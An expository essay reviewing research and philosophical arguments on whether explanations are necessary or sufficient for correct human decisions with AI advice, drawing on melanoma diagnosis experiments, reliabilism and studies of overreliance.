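# Whether explanations are necessary or sufficient for correct human decisions with AI assistance

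## What it means for an explanation to be necessary or sufficient

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives a person a recommendation, prediction or answer, and the person makes the final decision. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers on such decisions, with tasks ranging from bail decisions and cancer images to music recommendation. Many of the AI systems are opaque. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, engineers can inspect every operation a deep neural network performs, but there are too many to survey and single ones are hard to interpret, so nobody can explain why the network produced one output rather than another. Research on explainable AI tries to supply these explanations. An explanation here is anything that accompanies the AI's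 advice and purports to give the reason for it or show that it is right. The questions are whether a person needs an explanation to decide correctly, and whether having one is enough.

Suppose a family doctor is looking at a photograph of a dark spot on a patient's back. The software has labelled it "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer. The main alternative is a nevus, an ordinary mole. Below the label, the software gives a short paragraph of reasons: one half of the spot does not match the other, the border is ragged, and the colour varies. Without the paragraph, the doctor would have only the photograph and the label. The doctor's decision could be right or wrong with the paragraph, and right or wrong without it, which makes four combinations.

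| | The doctor decides rightly | The doctor decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Label with reasons** | The doctor checks the paragraph against the photograph, sees the ragged border and diagnoses a real melanoma | The label is wrong, the paragraph sounds medical, and the doctor agrees with it |
| **Label alone** | The label is right and the doctor follows it, or it is wrong and the doctor knows better | The doctor follows a wrong label or rejects a right one |

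People make both right and wrong decisions with AI advice, whether or not the advice comes with explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, compared the diagnoses of 76 dermatologists using plain AI advice with their diagnoses using advice and explanations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 79.9% with plain advice and 82.7% with explanations.

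In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an experiment very close to the doctor's case, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. In one of the wrong decisions, a classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma. The written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, and lay participants agreed with the classifier.

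In the strict sense, an explanation is necessary if nobody decides correctly without one, and sufficient if everybody who has one decides correctly. A single counterexample disproves either claim, and the table contains a counterexample to each. The disagreements are over looser claims that use the same two words.

### Three ambiguities

Explanations can be necessary or sufficient for a single correct decision or for a required average accuracy over many decisions. In the second case, they are necessary if people cannot reach that accuracy without them, and sufficient if adding them gets people there. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. Accuracy was 55.5%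 with explanations by human experts and 72.5% with explanations by a language model. If the required accuracy is 70%, the model's explanations were sufficient and, among these four kinds of help, necessary, but none of the four was sufficient for 80%. Even in the best group, participants recovered from only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, so many individual decisions were still wrong despite the higher average.

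Individual results can also differ from the average. Of the 76 dermatologists in the eye-tracking study, 34 did better with explanations than with plain advice, 22 did the same and 20 did worse. Some of that variation must be noise, but the group's average gain of 2.8 points doesn't guarantee that any one dermatologist will benefit.

A second ambiguity is between a correct decision and a justified one. A doctor who tosses a coin may make a correct decision, but without justification. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) states the norm that clinicians must support each diagnosis with identifiable evidence. A doctor who relies only on an AI's label doesn't meet that norm, even when the label is right. Buijsman similarly distinguishes outcome-based arguments for explanations, which are that they lead to better results, from procedural arguments,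 which are that people need them to contest decisions and keep control of their lives, whatever the results.

Accuracy figures cannot refute the claim that explanations are necessary if that claim rests on procedural grounds. The claim may also be about explaining something other than the AI. For Buijsman, it matters that people can explain the final decision, which a doctor can do by pointing to the border of the mole even if the classifier remains opaque.

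Then there is the question of what to compare with. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, gave 300 people one of two tasks, guessing from census data whether a person had a high income or guessing whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had its predictions, and a third had predictions with explanations. On the income task, people with explained predictions were clearly more accurate than people with no AI. So were people with plain predictions, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). On reoffending, none of the groups differed significantly. It would be true to report that explained AI improved decisions about income, and it would credit the explanation with what the advice may have done by itself. (With 50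 people in each condition, a small benefit could have escaped notice.)

In the skin experiment, lay accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with written reasons than without aid, but it was 4.8 points higher with only the label and a confidence score. That leaves about 2.9 points for the reasons, which Xu and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from zero. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) allows both comparisons because its 116 clinicians diagnosed first without AI, then with the AI's diagnoses, and then with diagnoses and explanations. Only the change between the second and third phases bears on whether the explanation was needed.

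### Mattering without being necessary or sufficient

An explanation can be neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for a correct decision and still make the difference. J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gives the example of a short circuit that investigators conclude caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

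In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if there are some X and Y such that

P occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y,

while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. In the doctor's case, P is the right diagnosis and A is the paragraph that mentions the ragged border. X is everything the paragraph needs in order to work: the spot is a melanoma whose border really is ragged, the photograph shows it, the doctor knows what a ragged border suggests and takes the time to look. Y covers the other routes to the right answer. The doctor might have recognised the melanoma unaided, or simply followed a correct label.

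Mackie notes that "nonredundant" describes A's role more exactly than "necessary", because something else might have filled the same role. A colleague pointing at the border would have helped as much as the paragraph did. He also holds that "A caused P" usually implies that the other routes to P were absent on that occasion. If the doctor would have followed the correct label anyway, the paragraph made no difference, however sensible it was. This is again the comparison with unexplained advice, but for a single decision. An experiment's average combines decisions that the explanation made correct with decisions it didn't affect and others it made worse.

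The useful thing to ask about explanations is therefore what X has to contain. Part of the answer depends on the kind of explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature-importance explanation shows which inputs most influenced the output. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a system that predicts house prices may give a lot of weight to the size of the plot and the number of rooms, and less to the distance from a school. For text, the explanation usually highlights words, and for images it is a heat map that colours the regions that contributed most. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a reliable heat map of a skin lesion should pick out features such as its border, pigment network or uneven colour. But Grad-CAM, a common method, may mark a broad area instead of a precise structure, and other maps can change substantially after a small alteration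 to the image.

Similar examples let people compare a case with others like it. Xu and colleagues showed some participants three other photographs that the classifier's internal measurements placed close to the one in question, all with the predicted label. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, as when a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were $10,000 higher. Other explanations are if-then rules, such as the anchors that Alufaisan and colleagues used, which name a few features that almost always lead to the same prediction, whatever the other features are.

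Written rationales give reasons in sentences, like the doctor's paragraph. A chain-of-thought explanation is a written rationale that a language model produces step by step along with its answer. Designers can also combine kinds of explanation. The melanoma system that the 116 clinicians used lists the suspicious characteristics in text and outlines where it detected them in the image.

These formats differ in subject matter as well as appearance. Feature weights, rules and counterfactuals describe how the system's output depends on its input, while the doctor's paragraph describes the mole.

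### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the system's output (Fok and Weld, *In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, even if it is unfaithful or its conclusion is false.

In the skin experiment, the researchers used their own classifier to make each diagnosis. They then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, and instructed it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, and it received the same instruction whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. Its explanation could be true of the mole, but it could match the classifier's actual process only by coincidence. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. These scores measure how well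 an explanation fits the image and supports a diagnosis, so a high score is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the classifier.

An explanation can also accurately describe what influences a system's output and still give a medically invalid reason for it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or not, and the explanation method pointed to blue and purple markings on the skin. To test this, the researchers added dots in those colors to images of plain skin. The dots affected the model's output on darker skin whether or not it had first seen worked examples, but on lighter skin only when it had not. The explanation had therefore identified a real influence on the output, though no dermatologist would accept a purple dot as a reason to suspect cancer.

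Being convincing is also different from being a good reason. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) draws on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which moved an agent to act, and normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. An explanation has to give motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones. The paper concludes that people can trust a model with good justifications even if nobody can explain it. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) objects to calling the outputs of explanation methods a system's reasons, because talk of reasons assumes recognisable concerns and beliefs, which an opaque model lacks. The paper argues that these outputs are better understood as causal explanations, and that calling them reasons could make users rely on the system too much.

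### Relying on advice appropriately

Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both, but researchers use the term in two senses, which Fok and Weld distinguish. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when a person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when a person follows whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment, given what they could know at the time.

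They prefer grading by strategy, and their examples are convincing. In one, two loan applications are identical and the system gives both the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. In another example, a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the system is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the system has acted sensibly, even when the system is wrong.

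Researchers still use outcome grading because it is easy and requires only the right answers. Strategy grading requires an estimate of whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, and that estimate depends on the information used. If only track records are available, the best policy is to always defer to whichever has the better record. Improving on that policy requires some knowledge about the particular case. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. An explanation could also provide such knowledge, though Fok and Weld think it rarely does unless it lets the person check the answer.

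Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding because AI help can improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI. In the skin experiment, the lay participants were right 69.7% of the time unaided and 75.8% with AI help, averaged over all the kinds of explanation. But the experimenters had chosen the images so that the classifier was right on 10 of every 12, or 83.3%, which means participants would have scored higher by copying every label.

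Good reliance does not guarantee high accuracy either. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right only 10% of the time, advising two people who can always tell when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both achieve complementary performance and nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Blake is still wrong 45% of the time.

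All of these standards apply to someone deciding a particular case. Developers also use explanations to debug a system, and auditors use them to decide whether it is fit for use. Faithfulness matters much more for those jobs because they examine the system itself. If a lung cancer classifier's heat map highlights an artefact outside the lung, a developer has learned something useful about the classifier even if the diagnosis for that patient was correct. The purple dots similarly exposed a flaw in the model, which is different from helping a doctor diagnose the next mole correctly.

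## The view that a reliable system needs no explanation

Several philosophers and medical researchers argue that if a classifier that labels a mole "melanoma" is reliable enough, the doctor has good reason to believe the label without an explanation. They think AI advice is no different from a thermometer reading. Most people would say that a parent who reads 39.2 °C on a digital thermometer is justified in believing the child has a fever, even if the parent doesn't know how the sensor works.

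### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that reliable systems in medicine need no explanation, and Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits him with stating this view first. Doctors have always used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the Stanford medical professor Nigam Shah says that doctors routinely prescribe 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. Doctors use these drugs because randomised trials showed a benefit.

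Theories about why a treatment ought to work have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. This was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. London therefore wants hospitals to judge AI systems as they judge drugs, by testing whether they work, preferably in randomised trials that measure patient outcomes.

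On this view, insisting on explanations can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose an opaque classifier misses 5 of every 100 melanomas and an explainable one misses 8. If doctors follow whichever system they have, a hospital that picks the explainable one leaves three more melanomas in every hundred undiagnosed. London, quoted by Buijsman, calls putting explainability ahead of accuracy "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". The argument therefore doesn't excuse a structural engineer who can't explain a design, because structural engineers do know why bridges stand up.

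Shah adds a case in which an explanation would hinder doctors. A model that predicted deaths in hospital relied partly on whether a priest had visited the patient. Doctors who learned this might distrust the model, since a priest's visit doesn't explain why the patient is dying. But the useful response at that stage is to call the family, and Shah says doctors can do that knowing only that the model was right nine of the last ten times it predicted a death within 24 hours. Shah thinks the law should require a causal explanation, however, when a system automatically denies people bail, loans or job interviews.

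### Justified belief without reasons

The thermometer example illustrates reliabilism, a position in the philosophy of knowledge. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. If the thermometer is stuck at 39.2 and the child's temperature happens to be 39.2, the parent's belief is true but not justified, because the display would have shown the same number for a healthy child.

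Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal statement compares two probabilities:

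P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy, given an unreliable system that was right before by luck).

Grote objects that this is a weak standard, since a system could pass by being slightly better than a bad one. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets a stricter standard. A reliable algorithm must have a tendency to give true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, not just a good score so far. Even this is too loose for chemotherapy, where no oncologist would accept a system that was right 51% of the time. The definition leaves open how reliable a system must be, which depends on the stakes and the available alternatives.

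Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. If a second algorithm produces a heat map to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heat map is faithful, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque. Explaining it with a third would only repeat the problem. At some point the doctor has to trust a process because it is reliable, and that process could be the classifier itself. This is a good argument against treating a heat map as proof of its own accuracy. It is weaker against the written reasons in the melanoma example, because a doctor can compare "the border is ragged" with the photograph without knowing anything about the program that wrote it.

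### What makes an algorithm reliable

If reliability is to replace explanation, people need some way to recognise it. Durán and Jongsma call the evidence for it "reliability indicators", and they take over four from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with real data;
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification;
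- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, including the judgement of the specialists who build, test and use the system.

Durán includes failures in the history too, citing Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Durán also includes open debate among scientists. After the AI system BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that it could weaken the body's defences against viruses. The debate helped establish which patients the proposal was acceptable for. Considering past failures and scientific debate does not require anyone to trace how the system reached a particular output.

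The indicators are supposed to rule out some systems that pass ordinary tests. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it ranked the criminal's as the more criminal-looking about 95% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the pictures, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give.

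Durán nevertheless holds that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because this network classifies them as one. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and how people interpret them, and the network has no connection to psychological or social research on crime. It only found a pattern in a particular set of faces. Developers can also raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings, so high accuracy by itself is poor evidence that the pattern will hold elsewhere.

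Durán's appeal to expert knowledge is better read as evidence about whether the network's accuracy is real than as a departure from reliabilism. A critic could call it a departure because a strict reliabilist would have to accept the network's outputs, whatever criminologists thought, if it really did pick out criminals with 95% accuracy in every new population. But experts have strong grounds to doubt that the accuracy would hold outside Wu and Zhang's photographs. They can reach that conclusion knowing only what went into the network and what the labels meant, without an explanation of any single output.

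### What people want explanations for

In *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) summarises the philosopher Maya Krishnan's (2020) argument that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, and that other means may serve as well.

One such aim is justification, meaning that a doctor should have grounds for accepting an output. According to Buijsman, Krishnan takes the reliabilist view that a sufficiently reliable process provides those grounds. Krishnan also doubts that an account of the network's workings would provide them. A person asked why they gave an answer might accurately describe which neurons fired, but that description would give no reason to think the answer is right.

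Another aim is preventing discrimination. Krishnan replies that people can detect bias from the distribution of outcomes. A hospital can compare how often its classifier misses melanomas on dark and on light skin, and some techniques for reducing such a gap don't require an explainable model. This seems right about detection, provided the hospital records skin tone and has enough melanomas in each group to compare. But the comparison wouldn't reveal the cause of the gap, which a developer may need to know to repair it.

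When a classifier's label conflicts with a doctor's own diagnosis, their track records can help the doctor decide which to accept. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the doctor is right 80% of the time, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the classifier is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, the classifier is therefore right 18 times out of 26, or about 69%, so the doctor should usually defer to it, even without an explanation. But this policy gives the doctor no way to identify the other 31% of disagreements, where the doctor is right. Grote worries that without knowing whether a system's grounds fit medical knowledge, clinicians can't tell when to override it.

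### Reasonable decisions

The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* sets out the position of Melissa McCradden, an AI ethicist, and Ian Stedman, a lawyer. They argue that a good clinical decision advances the goals of the patient's care and is legally defensible. Clinicians have traditionally met that standard by weighing all the available evidence in light of the patient's situation and wishes. An AI prediction is one more piece of evidence, and rarely the only one. The clinician must be able to defend the decision as a whole, and can do so without an explanation of how the model reached its prediction. McCradden and Stedman think requiring such explanations is currently a problem, partly because there is evidence that heat maps and lists of reasons can nudge clinicians towards worse decisions when the AI is wrong.

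This argument requires less deference than London's. The doctor looking at a mole can examine it, ask how long it has been changing and order a biopsy, and could defend the decision on those grounds alone. The argument works less well where the AI's prediction is most of the evidence. Grote mentions models that predict kidney failure from a patient's records far better than clinicians can, because there are too many relevant factors for a person to combine. A doctor who acts on one of those predictions has much less independent evidence, so the defence of the decision again depends on the model's reliability.

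### Whether past reliability carries over

Deep learning systems are more fragile than a thermometer, which works in much the same way on nearly everyone. Grote's main objection to London concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop and test a system and the data it receives in use. A hospital may have different patients or cameras, or label its records differently. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the drug's average effect will carry over to ordinary practice (though philosophers of science dispute how far), but an AI system's performance can drop in another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

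A model can also achieve high test accuracy by relying on features that are not signs of disease. Researchers who examined models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays found that many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A model that relies on text markers may become less accurate when a hospital prints them differently.

A change in the population can make a system's outputs less trustworthy even if its error rates stay the same. About 40% of Wu and Zhang's photographs were in the criminal group. If their network had flagged 90% of that group and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about 85% of the people it flagged would have belonged to the criminal group. In a population where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only about 8% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

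Rare errors are harder still, because an average can hide them. If a classifier is right on 97% of ordinary moles but on only 40% of an unusual melanoma that makes up 1% of cases, its overall accuracy is still 96.4%. Either the overall figure or the 40% could describe its reliability for a patient with that melanoma. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. A single judgement belongs to many types of process, each with its own reliability, and reliabilism needs a principled way to choose among them. Testing the rare type separately would help, but there may be few examples. A system that errs on one in twenty such cases would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes in a test of 30.

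Defenders of reliabilism have replies to much of this. London's approach would limit each system to the tasks people have tested it on and keep auditing it as conditions change. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that the list of indicators was never complete, and that a measure of the system's uncertainty about its outputs could be added. They also expect physicians to understand the input data and its quality, which would have helped with the dark images. Reliability was also never meant to guarantee that any single answer is correct. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), it gives a person "defeasible reasons", which further evidence can defeat.

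They can also point out that explanations don't remove the difficulty. Grote, who is not a reliabilist, accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to work well on new data. A heat map could show that a model relies on the text markers on X-rays, but so could a test on X-rays with different markers. Durán and Jongsma allow that transparency might be a further sign of reliability. At one point they even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. It would be more consistent to say that auditors may use explanations to find out whether a system is reliable, and the doctor can then rely on the auditors' findings.

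How much testing is enough remains unclear. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree that a good track record is sometimes sufficient. They see little risk for standardised scans of a single organ, and much more where inputs vary widely. They call robustness analysis a "promissory note" because nobody has said which conditions testers should vary. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) likewise says a system needs no explanation if the problem is well studied and the solution has been validated in real use, giving aircraft collision avoidance as an example. New medical software rarely has that kind of history.

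### Whether explainable systems are less accurate

London's argument about harm to patients works only if the explainable system is less accurate, since otherwise a hospital could have both accuracy and explainability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges developers to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. People can follow an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, from input to output. Grote reports that Rudin denies that deep learning is necessarily more accurate.

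Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability (Dziugaite et al., 2020; Nesvijevskaia et al., 2021; Wanner et al., 2021; Bell et al., 2022). But there can still be a trade-off for a particular task. The researcher Theodoros Evgeniou told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that opaque models were by far the most accurate in medical imaging and significantly better on some other datasets, but that there tended to be little difference on simpler data. So a hospital may lose no accuracy by choosing a simple model to predict risk from a dozen blood values, but may well lose some if it uses one to classify photographs of moles.

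The trade-off also arises only when explanations come from replacing the opaque model. Explanations added afterwards, like GPT-4V's in the skin experiment, leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged, so London's argument gives no reason to withhold them. Anyone who wants to leave them out has to argue that they don't help the doctor or that they do harm.

### From justified trust to correct decisions

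If reliabilism is right, and the hospital has tested its classifier thoroughly on patients like its own, the doctor is justified in trusting the label without an explanation. Durán and Jongsma say explicitly that this doesn't yet justify acting on the label. When a system correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction doesn't show which choice is better. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, similarly argue that reliability doesn't provide moral justification in high-stakes uses, and that institutions need robust human processes around the machine's outputs.

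Justified trust doesn't ensure a correct decision either. A doctor may have good reason to trust the classifier's label and still overrule it when it is right, which is why Buijsman objects that a system's accuracy is weak evidence of the accuracy of the people using it. Reliabilists can accommodate this by including the doctor in the process they assess. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* treats complementary performance as one indicator of the reliability of a human-AI team. But testing the classifier alone can't establish that this wider process is reliable, and whether explanations would make the process more reliable depends on how doctors respond to them.

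## The view that good decisions require explanations

Buijsman objects that accurate systems don't guarantee accurate decisions. The objection starts from the reliabilists' own assumption that only outcomes matter. If a doctor ignores a good classifier, the decisions are only as accurate as the doctor's own judgment. If the doctor copies every label, nobody catches the classifier's mistakes. Buijsman thinks people do both because they can't easily check whether opaque advice is right, and that good explanations would make checking easier.

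The argument needs evidence that people misuse accurate advice and that explanations reduce this misuse. There is plenty of evidence of misuse, but much less that explanations reduce it, because several of the experiments Buijsman cites didn't compare explained advice with unexplained advice.

### How people use accurate advice

Telling people how accurate a system is may not be enough for good decisions. Yin and colleagues (2019), whose results Buijsman reports, told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time and the second group 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's actual performance had some effect, but people who had seen it score only 55% still agreed with it about 75% of the time afterwards. Some of this agreement would have occurred without any advice, since people and models often reach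 the same answer. These results weaken the case for giving doctors a reliability figure instead of reasons, but they don't show that reasons would have worked better.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job candidates were good enough at maths to interview. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, of which the last 32 counted. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others each had an AI whose recommendations they knew to be right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, followed the advice more often and did slightly worse.

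Dell'Acqua argues that good advice makes checking seem like wasted effort. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, a recruiter can either follow the machine or make the effort to find the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. If the machine's advice is 75% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 0.8, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If the advice is 85% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and is right only 85% of the time. An explanation that reduced the effort of checking to 0.1 would raise the value of checking to 0.9 and make it worthwhile again. This fits Buijsman's claim that good explanations make answers easier to check, but Dell'Acqua didn't test any explanations.

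The measured effect was also small. Both groups with imperfect AI did better on average than the group without AI, and the difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua accounted for the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% system and 74.4% with the 85% system.

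Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from these figures. Recruiters with the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly, by about 11 decisions in every 100, so on balance they would have done better if they had been less attentive. Collins also points out that the recruiters read that one system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", and this wording could account for the difference. Whichever reading is right, the experiment shows that a 10-point improvement in a system need not improve the decisions people make with it.

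Buijsman describes a similar problem among 758 consultants at the firm BCG, some of whom used the language model GPT-4. On a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked the context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who worked without it. A short training session widened the gap, from 16% for untrained users to 29% for trained ones. Buijsman suspects that users copied the output with little thought. This is evidence of overreliance, but again it doesn't show what effect explanations would have.

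### Evidence that explanations help

Another experiment Buijsman cites is better evidence that explanations help than that people ignore good advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced that answer. Participants without the highlighting were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% after the advice. Buijsman attributes this to their ignoring a system that was 86% accurate.

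The system was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews for the experiment so that its advice was right exactly half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, so participants lost nothing on average by ignoring the advice. Buijsman also writes that participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, but that figure covers only the cases in which the participant was right and the AI was wrong.

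The explanations, given as highlighting, made the AI's advice more useful. Advice with highlighting raised accuracy by 2.45 percentage points, while advice without it lowered accuracy by 1.56 points, and the difference between those changes was significant (p = 0.02). Participants with highlighting still finished at only 56.3% accuracy. Participants without highlighting switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28.1% of the cases where it misled them, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. With highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.6%. The first increase was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the second was not significant.

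According to Buijsman, participants in Spatola (2024) solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them bare answers and others answers with explanations. People with bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and they went on relying on it just as much after its answers got worse. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall. Explanations therefore seem to protect people when a system gets worse. But Spatola also concludes that systems designed for efficiency improve immediate performance, so people could do better with bare answers if the system stays accurate.

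Buijsman also cites two studies in which explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check reduced overreliance (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023; de Jong and colleagues, 2025). In everyday life, people constantly explain important decisions to each other, and Buijsman thinks they probably wouldn't make the effort if it didn't lead to better decisions. This is suggestive at best, because people also give reasons to persuade others or to avoid blame. People can also ask a colleague follow-up questions about a reason, which they can't do with an AI explanation such as a heat map.

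### Correcting decisions afterwards

People sometimes correct a wrong decision after the person affected appeals or a developer finds the fault that caused it. Buijsman argues that appealing and finding faults are both harder when a system provides only an output. A process built around such a system might therefore start out more accurate than one that people can correct, but end up worse.

Suppose a bank turns down a loan application. If the bank used the wrong income figure, the applicant can object as soon as they know what data it used. But they may accept the facts and object to the reasoning. Perhaps the bank's system counted two years without a job as a sign of unreliability, when the applicant had spent them caring for a parent. They can't contest that without knowing the gap counted against them.

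Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose a procedure that might avoid the need for explanations. Applicants could suggest a different rule for deciding cases like theirs, and the existing system would have to outperform it. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly which cases an opaque system accepts and which it rejects, so it is hard to say how the suggested rule differs, or why it would be an improvement rather than just a rule that would accept this applicant.

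Developers have a different reason to know the causes of mistakes: they need to stop them happening again. Tesla's self-driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. That cause is easy to guess, but many errors are subtler. Buijsman expects explanations to allow more targeted repairs, but admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because often the only repair is to retrain the network on different data. Researchers at Anthropic have isolated parts of a language model that produce particular behaviour (Templeton and colleagues, 2024), but changing those parts can have unintended effects.

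These are good reasons for giving explanations to applicants and developers. They are weaker reasons for explaining each label to the doctor examining a mole. The explanations must also be faithful. If the bank gives the applicant a convincing but false reason, the applicant will contest the wrong thing.

### The objection that tests find little benefit

If explanations helped people use advice well, experiments ought to show it, but Buijsman acknowledges that they mostly don't. In the studies Buijsman cites, feature-importance scores and counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve people's reliance or accuracy. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) describes a more mixed record. Many studies found that explanations had no effect or even increased overreliance, but others found that they improved appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues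 list ten comparisons from five earlier studies. Explanations had a positive effect in three, a negative effect in three and no effect in four.

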